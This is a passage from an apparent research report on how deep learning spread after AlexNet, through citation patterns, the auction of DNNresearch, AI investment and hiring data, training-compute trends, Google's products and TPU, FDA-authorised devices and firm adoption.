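citation rank = β₁ × persistence + β₂ × persistence × D + other factors

D is 0 before 2013 and 1 from then on, so β₁ is the link between persistence and citations in the earlier period and β₂ is how much that link changed. The other factors include the person's previous citation rank and the number and standing of their co-authors. The equation also accounts for lasting differences between people and differences between years. It therefore measures whether a researcher's papers did better or worse in years when the researcher stayed unusually close to their earlier work.

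Before 2013, how far established researchers carried on as before made practically no difference to their citations. Across the years from 2013, a persistence score 10 points higher went with a citation rank about 1.8 points lower, enough to move a paper from the middle of the ranking to just below it. The effect was close to zero from 2013 to 2015, then grew to about 2.8 points by 2022.

After 2013, researchers whose persistence scores were 10 points higher published, on average, about 0.28 more papers a year at the two conferences. This may be because changing direction takes time, or because some of those who changed sent their papers to ICLR, which the main analysis leaves out. Adding the group's ICLR papers did not alter the main conclusions.

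Researchers who had published a lot were the slowest to change. Each additional paper in the previous year was associated with a persistence score about 3 points higher. Bao and colleagues describe previously successful researchers in general as slow to adapt, but persistence was much less strongly linked to citations. A citation rank 10 points higher was associated with a score only about 0.15 points higher. Researchers who mostly worked with familiar co-authors also changed less. After 2013, those still publishing at the conferences increasingly did so with new collaborators.

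None of this proves that persistence caused the loss of citations. Persistent researchers may simply have been working on topics that had gone out of fashion. When Bao and colleagues ranked papers only against others on the same topic in the same year, the penalty shrank by about a fifth, so fashion explains part of it but apparently not most. In a stricter test, they matched 926 pairs of researchers who had similar records before 2013 but differed in persistence afterwards. The more persistent ones published about 0.84 more papers a year, but their citation rank was only about one point lower, which could easily be chance (p = 0.34). Bao and colleagues point out that this test is less sensitive because it gives each person a single label for the whole decade.

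The number of researchers in the original group with a persistence score also fell, from 1,398 in 2012 to 588 in 2015. The selection must account for some of this drop, since everyone in the group had to have published by 2012 but nobody had to publish afterwards. Those who dropped out of the data tended to have fewer publications and citations, but were as persistent as those who stayed. The penalty is slightly larger when they are put back into the data at their earlier level of success. The study provides little evidence on whether they took up deep learning somewhere else.

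### Other sciences

Outside computer science, deep learning spread later and started from very low levels. In *Deep Learning in Science* (2020), Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier searched the titles, keywords and abstracts of papers in Web of Science, a large database of publications, for 30 phrases such as "deep learning" and "convolutional neural network". They found 260,459 documents from 1990 to 2018. Even in 2018, such papers were a tiny share of all papers.

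| Area | Share of papers in 2018 | Growth of the share from 2017 to 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology, including computer science | 2.6% | about 18% |
| Physical sciences | 1.02% | 42% |
| Life sciences and biomedicine | 0.3% | 47.3% |

The areas with the smallest shares were growing fastest, as expected if they were earlier on the same kind of S-shaped curve. Even if the share in the life sciences had kept growing by 47.3% a year, it would have taken another six years to reach 3%.

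These figures probably overstate the use of deep learning, because the search phrases include "neural network", which also covers older networks with few layers. Only 15,085 of the documents contain the phrase "deep learning". The broader search also shows an earlier boom in neural networks. The number of papers was growing by about 10% a year around 2005. Growth slowed around 2010, then recovered steadily to about 20% a year in 2018, with no sudden jump on this measure in 2012 or 2013.

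The papers also moved out of computing journals. Around 1990, about 70% of the life science papers in the sample also counted as computer science, but by 2018 only about 20% did. Bianchini and colleagues take this as a sign that biologists and medical researchers had begun to use the methods for their own questions, whereas most earlier work had been done jointly with computer scientists.

*From inference to prediction* (Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski, 2026) covers a longer period and gives a more precise date for the main change. It uses 4.9 million papers from 1990 to 2025 whose titles or abstracts mention at least one of 255 machine learning techniques. The share of such papers in the scientific literature jumped in 2015. The jump was largest in the physical sciences, which here include computer science and engineering, but was also noticeable in the health, life and social sciences.

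Their list is very broad, and the technique that appears most often is logistic regression, a statistical method far older than deep learning, so the total is a poor measure of deep learning alone. Since about 2015, papers that mention deep learning have increased faster than the scientific literature as a whole in all four areas. Logistic and linear regression have made up a shrinking share of machine learning since 2016, and in the health and social sciences they are now growing more slowly than the fields as a whole.

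All these counts depend on authors naming their methods in a title or abstract, which they often don't do once a method is routine. Only 3% of medical papers in the period mention any of the 255 techniques, although logistic regression alone has been a standard tool in medicine for decades. Mentions of convolutional networks levelled off and then declined after 2021. Méndez Isla and colleagues attribute this to the arrival of Transformers, but some authors may also have stopped considering convolutional networks worth mentioning.

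## Hiring, acquisitions and investment

Within two months of the Florence workshop, four companies were bidding for the three people who had built AlexNet. Across the field, investment in AI companies and the share of job advertisements listing AI skills both rose through the 2010s, but the first signs of faster growth in either appear between 2015 and 2017. The computing power that researchers used to train AI systems began to grow faster around 2010, before the 2012 contest.

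### The bidding for a few researchers

The Chinese search company Baidu made the first offer, $12 million for the rights to Hinton's work, according to Technology Times. Hinton wondered whether he could get more. On a Toronto lawyer's advice, he founded DNNresearch with Krizhevsky and Sutskever and put the company up for auction. *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy* (Metz, 2021) places the sale in Room 731 of Harrah's, a hotel at Lake Tahoe, in December 2012. Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, then a two-year-old London start-up, bid by email.

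Google won, and the University of Toronto's *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google* (2013) announced the purchase on 12 March 2013. *Google buys machine learning startup* (2013) reported that Google did not disclose the price. It is usually given as $44 million, including in BestHub's *How Baidu Almost Snagged Hinton*, which takes its account of the auction from Metz's book. The company had three people and no product. If the figure is right, Google paid almost $15 million per person, and nearly four times Baidu's first offer in total.

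Google also offered computing power. Peter Norvig, one of its research directors, told MIT Technology Review that the company had asked Hinton whether he would like to run models 100 times bigger than anyone else's. Hinton took a part-time job at Google.

Other companies followed within about a year.

| Date | Event | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Google starts its deep learning project, Google Brain | – |
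| October 2012 | AlexNet wins the ImageNet contest | – |
| December 2012 | Four companies bid for DNNresearch | $44 million |
| January 2013 | Baidu sets up its Institute of Deep Learning | – |
| December 2013 | Facebook names Yann LeCun head of its new AI laboratory | – |
| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind | $400 million to $650 million |

The DeepMind prices come from press reports of the time, which gave different figures. That month the blog Marginally Interesting (2014) noted that companies had already invested heavily in machine learning, but never at such prices. It also mentioned a new Amazon research laboratory, led by a former Microsoft and Facebook employee, with offices in Seattle, Berlin and Bangalore.

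Google Brain was more than a year old when AlexNet won, and Google's speech researchers had already trained deep networks on thousands of hours of recordings. The company had also been hiring well-known academics for other work, such as Sebastian Thrun for its self-driving car. Google therefore expanded an existing effort when it bought DNNresearch. Facebook had no comparable laboratory before LeCun arrived.

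These events show that a few companies were willing to pay very large sums for deep learning researchers within 15 months of the contest. Working out how many years of change at the pre-2012 rate any jump in prices represents would require a record of what companies paid for research groups before then. The two known prices are also hard to compare, since DeepMind was a much larger company than DNNresearch.

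### Investment in AI companies

Purchases like these barely affect the totals. The $44 million paid for DNNresearch equals 0.3% of worldwide corporate investment in AI in 2013, and even the highest reported price for DeepMind equals only 3.4% of the 2014 figure. The totals cover money that flows into AI companies but not what large firms spend on their own research, so they exclude the salaries at Facebook's new laboratory.

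The totals come from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's HAI institute, which uses data from the firm Quid. The index defines corporate investment as the sum of mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes, private investment and public offerings. Private investment is private financing, such as venture capital, for AI companies that have received more than $1.5 million since 2013. In 2025, private investment made up $345 billion of the $582 billion in corporate investment.

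The last column of the table shows what corporate investment would have been if it had kept growing at 32% a year, its average rate for 2013 to 2016.

| Year | Corporate investment ($ billion) | Change from previous year | At the 2013–16 growth rate ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 14.6 | – | 14.6 |
| 2014 | 19.0 | +31% | 19.3 |
| 2015 | 25.4 | +34% | 25.5 |
| 2016 | 33.8 | +33% | 33.8 |
| 2017 | 53.7 | +59% | 44.8 |
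| 2018 | 79.6 | +48% | 59.3 |
| 2019 | 103.3 | +30% | 78.5 |
| 2020 | 221.9 | +115% | 103.9 |
| 2021 | 360.7 | +63% | 137.6 |
| 2022 | 253.3 | −30% | 182.2 |
| 2023 | 201.0 | −21% | 241.3 |
| 2024 | 253.0 | +26% | 319.4 |
| 2025 | 581.7 | +130% | 423.0 |

Investment grew very steadily from 2013 to 2016. Growth first sped up in 2017, five years after the contest, and the largest rise before 2025 came in 2020. Investment then fell in 2022 and 2023, ending below the level it would have reached by growing steadily at the early rate. Over the whole period it grew by an average of 36% a year, only slightly faster than in 2013 to 2016, so the figures provide little evidence of a lasting change in the growth rate.

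The 2017, 2020 and 2025 figures are 2.1, 17 and 50 years ahead of the 2013–16 trend on a linear scale, and 0.6, 1.7 and 2 years ahead on a logarithmic scale. A logarithmic scale is the natural choice for money that grows by a percentage each year, and on that scale none of these jumps comes close to AI Impacts' threshold of 10 years.

The series starts in 2013, so it has no baseline from before AlexNet, which is a bigger problem for dating any effect of the contest. *Million-dollar babies* (2016), an article in *The Economist*, gives the only earlier figure that is at all comparable. Technology giants such as Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu spent about $8.5 billion on deals in 2015, according to Quid, roughly four times as much as in 2010. That is growth of 32% a year, the same rate as for total corporate investment between 2013 and 2015.

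The match suggests that growth continued at the same rate after 2012, but it is far from proof. The *Economist* figure covers a handful of large buyers, while the Stanford series covers all investors. Two dates are also too few to show when the growth happened. The large buyers would have reached the same total in 2015 if their spending had been flat until 2012 and then grown by 59% a year.

The definitions also affect the shape of the series. An acquisition pays a company's previous owners, so several big takeovers can raise a year's total without paying for much new research. Quid's private investment figures also leave out Chinese government guidance funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023, according to Stanford HAI. That is more than the $132 billion of private investment China received from 2013 to 2025.

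### Job advertisements

Records of job advertisements start before the contest. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2022) uses advertisements that the firm Burning Glass collected from about 40,000 company websites and job boards in the United States. Burning Glass removed duplicates and listed the skills each employer asked for. The main sample covers nearly all vacancies posted online from January 2010 to October 2018.

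Acemoglu and colleagues counted an advertisement as an AI vacancy if it asked for at least one of 33 skills. These include deep learning, neural networks and image recognition, but also support vector machines and random forests, which are older methods that do not involve deep learning. An advertisement for an expert in the kind of classifier that AlexNet beat would therefore be counted. The researchers also made a broader count that added data science and other related skills, but they relied mainly on the narrow one because the broader one might include ordinary computing work.

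They found that AI vacancies rose rapidly from 2010 and markedly faster from around 2015 or 2016. Their slides for a 2021 talk, *AI and Jobs*, show the narrow share rising from 0.1% to 0.6% of vacancies over the period. The increase occurred in every industry but was strongest in information, professional and business services, finance and manufacturing.

Alekseeva and colleagues (2021) studied American job advertisements from 2010 to 2019 and found growing demand for AI skills and considerably higher wages for workers who had them, according to the review *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's *Recent Trends in Demand for AI Skills* (2024) used the same data source, by then renamed Lightcast, to count advertisements that mentioned at least one of 173 AI skills. Their share rose from 0.16% in 2010 to 0.84% in 2019, in line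 with both earlier studies.

Other counts give different levels and growth rates, partly because they use different skill lists.

| Count | What qualifies | First share | Last share | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Atlanta Fed | Any of 173 AI skills | 0.16% (2010) | 0.84% (2019) | 20% |
| United States, later Atlanta Fed count | At least one AI skill | 0.5% (2010) | 1.7% (2024) | 9% |
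| United States, AI Index | Machine learning skills | 0.1% (2013) | 0.5% (2020) | 26% |
| Australia | Any of five AI skills | 0.13% (2012) | 1.3% (2019) | 39% |

The second row comes from Hujber, the third from *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) and the fourth from *Skill-driven Recommendations for Job Transition Pathways* (2020). The two Atlanta Fed counts nearly agree on 2024, though the first count's figure of 1.62% covers only January to August. They differ by a factor of three on 2010, so the share grew tenfold over the period by one count and little more than tripled by the other. Lightcast revises its historical data, which may explain part of the difference. The early figures are the least certain, and they are the ones most needed to measure a change in 2012.

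In Australia, the number of job advertisements asking for one of the five skills rose 17-fold, from 783 to 13,399. Their share of all job advertisements rose only about tenfold because the total number also grew.

### When the demand for AI skills steepened

Acemoglu and colleagues date the acceleration to 2015 or 2016. The Atlanta Fed, using data from the same company, describes the rise from 2010 to 2019 as steady and dates an acceleration to 2024. The two descriptions are easier to reconcile if the share grew by a constant percentage each year. For example, growth of 20% a year from 0.16% in 2010 adds only 0.03 percentage points in 2011 but 0.14 points in 2019. On an ordinary chart, the line appears to turn upwards in the middle of the decade, although the growth rate never changes.

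Whether demand accelerated after 2019 also depends on whether one measures growth in percentage points or as a percentage. The Atlanta Fed's share rose by about 0.08 percentage points a year from 2010 to 2019 and by about 0.16 points a year from 2019 to 2024, but its percentage growth slowed from 20% to about 14% a year.

Acemoglu and colleagues found that Burning Glass's total number of vacancies moved together with an official survey's, except for a dip in the Burning Glass figures between 2015 and 2017. They think this is probably because the official survey counts vacancies open on one day of the month, while Burning Glass counts new ones. But if Burning Glass missed some non-AI advertisements in those years, the measured AI share would have risen even if the true share had not. If it missed 10% of them, a true share of 0.30% would appear as 0.33%. That error is far too small to explain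 a sixfold rise, though it could make a gradual increase look sharper in 2015 or 2016.

The wording of job advertisements also changed. According to the Atlanta Fed, machine learning terms made up 40% to 50% of the AI skills mentioned between 2010 and 2016, while terms containing "AI" made up only 10% to 20%. By 2024, machine learning terms had fallen to 30% and terms containing "AI" had risen to 45%. Employers who added a fashionable term to a description of the same work would have raised the count of AI terms without creating a new kind of job.

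The best estimate is therefore that the trend in American job advertisements changed slope in 2015 or 2016, without an obvious jump, but even this is uncertain. None of the studies reports a jump in 2012 or 2013. According to the Atlanta Fed, demand was concentrated in very few occupations until 2015, and as late as 2017 it still came mostly from a few computing and mathematical jobs. The most expensive hires of the period also do not appear in these data, because a company that hires people by buying their three-person start-up does not need to advertise the jobs.

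### Computing power for training

Another way to track spending is to estimate training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions, that processors carry out to train a system. This total depends on the number of chips, their speed and how long they run, so it reflects budgets as well as hardware.

In 2018, OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, the best-known analysis of training compute. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated the compute used to train 15 systems and found that it had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. A 2019 addendum added 10 older systems and found a doubling time of about two years before 2012. The two analyses suggest that compute growth sped up sharply in 2012, the year of AlexNet.

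Sevilla, Heim and colleagues repeated the analysis with 123 systems from 1952 to 2022 in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022). They chose systems that were heavily cited, historically important, clearly better than earlier ones or in notable use. If a paper did not report training compute, they estimated it from the network's size or from the number and speed of the processors. They expect most of their estimates to be accurate to within a factor of two, which matters little when the systems' training compute differs by a factor of a billion or more.

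They fitted straight lines to the logarithm of compute:

log₁₀(compute) = a + bt

Here t is time in years and b is the number of factors of ten by which compute grows in a year. The doubling time in months is 12 × log₁₀(2) / b, or about 3.6/b, so a slope of b = 0.6 means compute doubles every six months.

| Systems | Period | Number | Doubling time in months | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1952 to 2009 | 19 | 21.3 | 16.2 to 31.3 |
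| All | 1952 to 2011 | 26 | 19.6 | 15.6 to 25.0 |
| All | 2010 to 2022 | 98 | 5.6 | 5.0 to 6.2 |
| All | 2012 to 2022 | 91 | 5.7 | 4.9 to 6.7 |
| All | September 2012 to December 2017 | 31 | 3.7 | 2.8 to 6.2 |
| Without the largest systems | September 2012 to December 2017 | 24 | 4.5 | 3.2 to 7.8 |

Training compute grew by a factor of about 1.5 a year before 2010 and by a factor of more than 4 a year afterwards. The earlier rate was roughly in line with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, so researchers could have kept up that pace by buying newer chips. If hardware kept improving at the same rate after 2010, other changes, such as the use of graphics processors, more chips and longer training, must have contributed a factor of almost 3 each year.

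Sevilla and colleagues date the change to about 2010 but saw no sudden jump at that point. Their trend lines cannot establish the exact year, because only seven systems in the collection date from 2010 and 2011, and moving them from one side of the break to the other changes the later doubling time by just a tenth of a month.

Sevilla and colleagues prefer 2010 as the date of the break for historical reasons. Researchers were training neural networks on graphics processors by 2006, and by 2010 some networks had as many layers as AlexNet. Several of these early networks beat the best previous results on tests of handwritten digits, traffic signs and language. Speech researchers had also begun to adopt deep networks before the 2012 contest. Sevilla and colleagues accept 2012 as a reasonable alternative, so the compute record is compatible with a break that year but does not single it out.

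### Why OpenAI found faster growth

OpenAI's analysis began its fast trend with AlexNet, so it could not have detected an earlier start. Seven systems from the two years before AlexNet are too few to change the fitted rate, but they make 2010 as plausible a start date as 2012.

The choice of systems at the later end of the period explains most of the difference in speed. In late 2015, DeepMind's AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, became the first of a group of very large systems that used roughly 100 times as much compute as others of the time. OpenAI's period ended in December 2017 with another of them, AlphaZero. A jump near the end of the data makes a fitted straight line steeper, which shortens the estimated doubling time. When Sevilla and colleagues fitted a line to all their systems from the same period, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's. Without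 the largest systems it was 4.5 months, and over the longer period to 2022 it was 5.7.

Over five years, compute grows about 200,000-fold if it doubles every 3.4 months and about 1,500-fold if it doubles every 5.7 months.

Later systems fit the slower estimate better. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017, according to an analysis by Lyzhov that Sevilla and colleagues cite. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest system of 2020 would have used several hundred times as much as AlphaGo Zero. Sevilla and colleagues conclude that very large systems form a separate trend, in which compute started far above the old trend but doubled only about every ten months. They also allow for a simpler explanation, a single trend that slowed after 2017.

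The case for two trends relies partly on judgment, because the researchers first picked out the unusually large systems by eye and then chose a numerical threshold that gave the same division. Other thresholds gave similar growth rates, but the group contains only about 20 systems, and the researchers say they are not confident in the distinction.

If the distinction is right, training compute began growing faster around 2010 and then jumped in late 2015. A hundredfold jump equals about three years of growth at the rate of the time, or almost 12 years at the rate before 2010. Unlike the earlier change, the jump probably came from a few companies deciding to spend far more on single projects. Sevilla and colleagues cite rough cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero and $4.6 million for GPT-3. Google had bought DeepMind, which built AlphaGo Zero, in January 2014, less than two years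 before the jump.

Epoch AI, which Sevilla went on to direct, updated the estimate in *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4–5x per Year* (2024). At that rate, training compute doubles every five to six months, close to the 2022 result, so the fast growth that started around 2010 had continued for well over a decade.

### Sales of chips to data centres

The Toronto team trained AlexNet on two gaming cards made by Nvidia, which later became the main supplier of chips for AI. The company's annual reports list sales to data centres separately from sales to gamers. Data-centre revenue rose 7%, from $317 million in the fiscal year that ended in January 2015 to $339 million a year later. Over the next two years it rose 145% to $830 million, then 133% to $1.93 billion. It reached $2.98 billion in the year that ended in January 2020, but growth had slowed to 2%.

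Nvidia's fiscal years start in late January, so the turn came in 2016, more than three years after the contest. It looks like a step in the yearly figures, although growth remained high for another two years. These sales are an imperfect measure of AI spending because they include chips for scientific computing and remote desktops. They also exclude the gaming cards that researchers such as the Toronto team used to train networks, so deep learning could have spread through university laboratories for years without affecting these sales.

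Spending has since grown far beyond its level in the 2010s. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $115 billion in the year that ended in January 2025. According to Stanford HAI, corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025, and the number of private investments of more than $1 billion each rose from 15 in 2024 to 28 in 2025.

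## When the methods reached products, firms and the economy

Google put deep networks into its products within months or a few years of the research behind them. Other uses came much later. The first U.S. medical device recorded as using deep learning dates from about four years after AlexNet, and in 2018 fewer than 6% of American firms used any of five AI technologies. Any effect on national output is even harder to find, because official productivity figures combine AI's effects with those of everything else in the economy.

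### Speech and photo search

People who spoke to an Android phone in the summer of 2012 were probably already using a neural network, according to Vanhoucke (2012), in *Speech Recognition and Deep Learning*. Google had put one into Jelly Bean, its newest phone software, and it reduced speech recognition errors by more than 20%. The post appeared on 6 August, almost eight weeks before the ImageNet contest deadline, so AlexNet cannot have prompted the launch. Google's researchers first presented the work in September, at a conference.

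As in the research systems, the network replaced only the Gaussian mixture model, which had been the industry's standard for 30 years, according to *Google voice search* (Sak, Senior and colleagues, 2015). Users spoke to their phones as before and got fewer mistakes. Microsoft's *DNN Research Improves Bing Voice Search* describes how experiments in the summer of 2010 led to a similar change at that company.

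Neural networks for speech recognition reached products about two years after Microsoft's 2010 result on Bing voice searches, the first with a large vocabulary. The lag could be more than two decades if counted from the first proofs of concept, which Vanhoucke dates to the late 1980s, describing the next 20 years as a dry spell. The shorter figure is more useful here because the early networks had not yet beaten the standard method on anything a company would want to sell.

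A single product launch also doesn't show when a whole company switched methods. Google Voice used Gaussian mixture models to transcribe voicemail from its launch in 2009 until 2015, according to *The neural networks behind Google Voice transcription* (Beaufays, 2015). Google had replaced those models on Android three years earlier.

Google's photo search descends directly from AlexNet. It launched on 23 May 2013 for pictures stored on the company's social network, Google+ (Google, 2013). A user could type "car" or "flower" and find photographs that nobody had labelled. According to *Improving Photo Search* (Rosenberg, 2013), Google's engineers used the company's own software after the contest to train networks similar to the winning one. On their test pictures, these networks had double the average precision of the other approaches they had tried. Google then acquired the rights to the Toronto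 team's technology and adapted it to run on its own computers.

Google's engineers adapted the network to a new set of categories, because few people search their photos for anything as specific as one of ImageNet's 130 kinds of canine. They started with about 2,000 categories taken from popular labels on Google+ and trained the network on about 5,000 pictures of each, five times as many as ImageNet offered. They then kept only the 1,100 categories it recognised most precisely. A contest team could not have dropped the other 900 or so, because contest entries are scored on every category.

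The training pictures came from the web, where a photograph of a flower usually shows a single, carefully framed flower. Personal photographs are messier, but the network worked well on them too. It did mistake a banana slug for a snake and a donkey for a dog. Rosenberg considered such errors reasonable, the kind a person might make, and they caused users little trouble.

Google launched photo search just over seven months after the Florence workshop and ten weeks after the University of Toronto announced the sale of DNNresearch. Few other organisations could have done the same in 2013. Google needed no outside approval, already had the users and their pictures, and could add the feature without removing anything.

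### A chip for expected voice traffic

Once a network is in a product, the cost of running it grows with the number of users. Engineers distinguish training, which sets a network's internal numbers, from inference, which uses the finished network to answer a request. AlexNet had to classify 100,000 test photographs once, while a popular product may have to answer that many requests in minutes.

Google had considered special chips since 2006 without building one, according to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017). The few programs that would have benefited could run practically for free on spare capacity in the company's data centres. This changed in 2013 with a projection that Google would have to double its data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day and deep networks did the recognition. Slides for a talk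 on the same chip, *In-Data Center Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, give a higher estimate of two to three times the whole fleet if the company used only ordinary processors.

Google therefore designed its own chip for inference, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), and bought graphics processors for training. It aimed for ten times the performance per dollar of a graphics processor, and had the TPU running in its data centres 15 months after the project began.

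The chip has 65,536 units, arranged in a 256 by 256 grid, that each multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. It loads a block of the network's internal numbers into the grid, then passes the data through from one side, so that each number it fetches from memory is used in many multiplications. This saves energy because fetching a number takes far more energy than multiplying it. Google also rounded the numbers to eight-bit whole numbers, which are usually accurate enough for inference. Multiplying two of these can take a sixth of the energy of the 16-bit fractional arithmetic it replaces.

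The TPU ran Google's own programs on average 15 to 30 times faster than the ordinary processors and graphics processors in the company's data centres at the time. Part of this advantage arose because graphics processors are most efficient when they handle many requests together, but products had to answer users too quickly to wait for a batch to fill up.

Jouppi and colleagues also list what the chips were used for in July 2016. Simple networks without convolution, including one that helped rank search results, took up 61% of the deployed chips. Recurrent networks took up 29%. Convolutional networks, the kind that won the ImageNet contest, took up 5%, and one of the paper's two examples of them is the Go program AlphaGo. These shares don't measure how much people valued each product, and some networks ran on other hardware. Still, image recognition was evidently a small part of the work for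 the largest early user of deep learning.

The decision is also a clear example of spending on expected use, because Google committed to the chip when the traffic was only projected. The chip then made other launches cheaper, including one in translation.

### Translation

Neural translation took about two years to go from research to product. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le published their system in September 2014, and Google launched one on 27 September 2016, for Chinese to English only. Le and Schuster (2016), in *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale*, write that the earlier systems were not fast or accurate enough for Google Translate. Those systems had trouble with rare words, and the first design failed on long sentences because it had to encode the whole sentence as one list of numbers.

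Within months, researchers solved the problem of long sentences with a design called attention, which lets the network that writes the translation look back at every word of the original. Google did not start work on a product until a year after the 2014 paper. *Moving to Neural Machine Translation at Google* (Schuster, 2017) reports that the project began in September 2015, produced its first results on Google's own data in February 2016, and launched that September. The team had expected this to take three years. Better algorithms and the TPU cut the time the system needed per sentence from ten seconds to 0.2 seconds in two months.

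Chinese to English accounted for about 18 million translations a day, less than 2% of the more than one billion that Schuster reported for the whole service in 2017. Google added eight languages by November 2016, seven more in March 2017 and 26 in April, and had 97 by August. Although Google controlled the whole product, it took almost another year to extend the method from one language pair to nearly all of them.

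Users got the improvement all at once, although researchers had taken two years to bring the neural method level with the old one in laboratories. Google's human raters scored translations from 0 to 6, and the company normally considered a gain of 0.1 worth launching. The new system gained 0.6 for Chinese to English. Schuster says some languages improved as much as they had in the previous ten years combined, which would put them close to the ten-year threshold that AI Impacts uses for a substantial jump. Such jumps are typical when a company replaces a product only once the new version is clearly better.

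| Product | Research result | Launch | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android speech recognition | Microsoft's voice search result, 2010 | Summer 2012 | about 2 years |
| Photo search | AlexNet, October 2012 | May 2013 | 7 months |
| Google Voice transcription | Microsoft's voice search result, 2010 | 2015 | about 5 years |
| Chinese-to-English translation | Neural translation, September 2014 | September 2016 | 2 years |

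These products all came from one unusually well-equipped company, which also chose which launches to write about. They show how short the lag could be, but they don't establish the typical lag.

### Medical devices

Companies usually need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell diagnostic software in the United States. The FDA keeps a public list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) analysed all 1,614 entries up to June 2026. The yearly counts below come from IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) and agree with Alshahrani's totals.

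| Year | New authorisations | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2015 | 42 in total | – |
| 2016 | 18 | – |
| 2017 | 27 | +50% |
| 2018 | 65 | +141% |
| 2019 | 80 | +23% |
| 2020 | 114 | +43% |
| 2021 | 129 | +13% |
| 2022 | 162 | +26% |
| 2023 | 226 | +40% |
| 2024 | 235 | +4% |
| 2025 | 335 | +43% |
| January to June 2026 | 181 | – |

The list has only 42 entries from its first 21 years, so there can't have been a large rise in 2012 or 2013. The biggest proportional increase came in 2018, and the biggest in absolute numbers in 2025. Alshahrani estimates average growth of 35% a year from 2016 to 2025, with a 95% range of 27% to 44%. So the number of entries began a long, steep rise three or four years after the contest.

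The first entry dates from 1995, so not every entry uses deep learning. An early database, *The state of artificial intelligence-based FDA-approved medical devices and algorithms*, lists 29 devices that FDA announcements described in terms of AI. It dates the first, Arterys Cardio DL, to November 2016. The device analyses heart scans, and its announcement mentions deep learning. According to *With an eye to AI and autonomous diagnosis* (Keane and Topol, 2018), the first system authorised to make a diagnosis entirely on its own was IDx-DR, in April 2018. It examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes.

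The list records permission to sell a device, not how many hospitals use it. The FDA warns in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* that the list is not comprehensive, because staff find devices mainly by searching for AI terms in the published summaries, so the count depends partly on how manufacturers describe their software. The list also counts new versions of a product separately, and Alshahrani finds 1,195 distinct devices among the 1,614 entries. About a quarter of the entries are ordinary imaging equipment, such as ultrasound machines and scanners, with AI functions built in.

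Still, the list is one of the better records of how the image recognition methods spread. Radiology accounts for 76% of the entries. As of June 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) found no sign that the FDA had authorised any device based on generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes pictures. These numbers don't include chatbots, though the chatbot boom after 2022 may have drawn money and attention to medical AI.

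### What slows the regulated uses

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and most AI devices fall into the middle one. Their makers usually apply through a procedure called 510(k), which requires them to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Of the 1,614 authorisations, 96% took this route. A new kind of device with moderate risk has no such predecessor and needs a fuller review, called De Novo. The riskiest devices need clinical evidence of their own.

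This system slows the first device of a kind more than later ones. Alshahrani counts 40 De Novo authorisations, of which 22 each opened a category; later applicants used these categories for another 181 devices through the easier procedure. Growth would therefore be slow at first and then faster, even if the technology improved at a constant rate.

FDA review also makes it harder to change a product. The agency judges a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, so a manufacturer that retrains its network may have to apply again. Google, by contrast, could replace its translation system whenever it had a better one. In 2022 Congress allowed manufacturers to have planned changes approved in advance, but according to IntuitionLabs, only about 10% of the AI devices cleared in 2025 came with such a plan.

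Yet FDA review accounts for little of the delay after 2012. IntuitionLabs gives a median of 142 days from application to clearance in 2025. The company behind Arterys Cardio DL applied in 2016 (the first two digits of its file number, K163253, give the year), so most of the four years had passed by then. The agency also did not generally require long trials. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* examined 717 radiology devices and found that only 33 of them, or 5%, had undergone prospective testing, in which researchers plan the test before collecting the cases.

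The earlier stages probably took longer. A developer has to obtain medical images, pay specialists to label them, and build something that works with a hospital's equipment, whereas ImageNet's contestants got their labelled photographs for free. The prospect of a review may also have discouraged some companies from starting, and those companies would not appear on the list.

By mid-2024, Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, had set payments for only about ten authorised AI devices, according to a trade report cited by IntuitionLabs. Hospitals would have had to pay for most of the others from their own budgets.

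Factories also adopted AI slowly, even though they didn't need approval from a regulator like the FDA. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, used a compulsory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 manufacturing plants. In 2021, nine years after AlexNet, 22.8% of plants reported any use of AI, and the figure was far lower when the researchers accounted for how intensively each plant used it. Use was more common in large plants with structured production management, and in plants with cloud computing and predictive software, but not in those with older on-site computer systems. Plants that had not yet modernised their data would have had to do so before adopting AI.

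### Firms in 2018

The first large survey of AI use across the American economy, the 2018 Annual Business Survey, came six years after the contest and covered 850,000 firms. In *AI adoption in America*, McElheran, Li and colleagues (2022) analysed the results and found that fewer than 6% of firms used any of five technologies: machine learning, machine vision, voice recognition, natural language processing, and self-driving vehicles in warehouses or factories.

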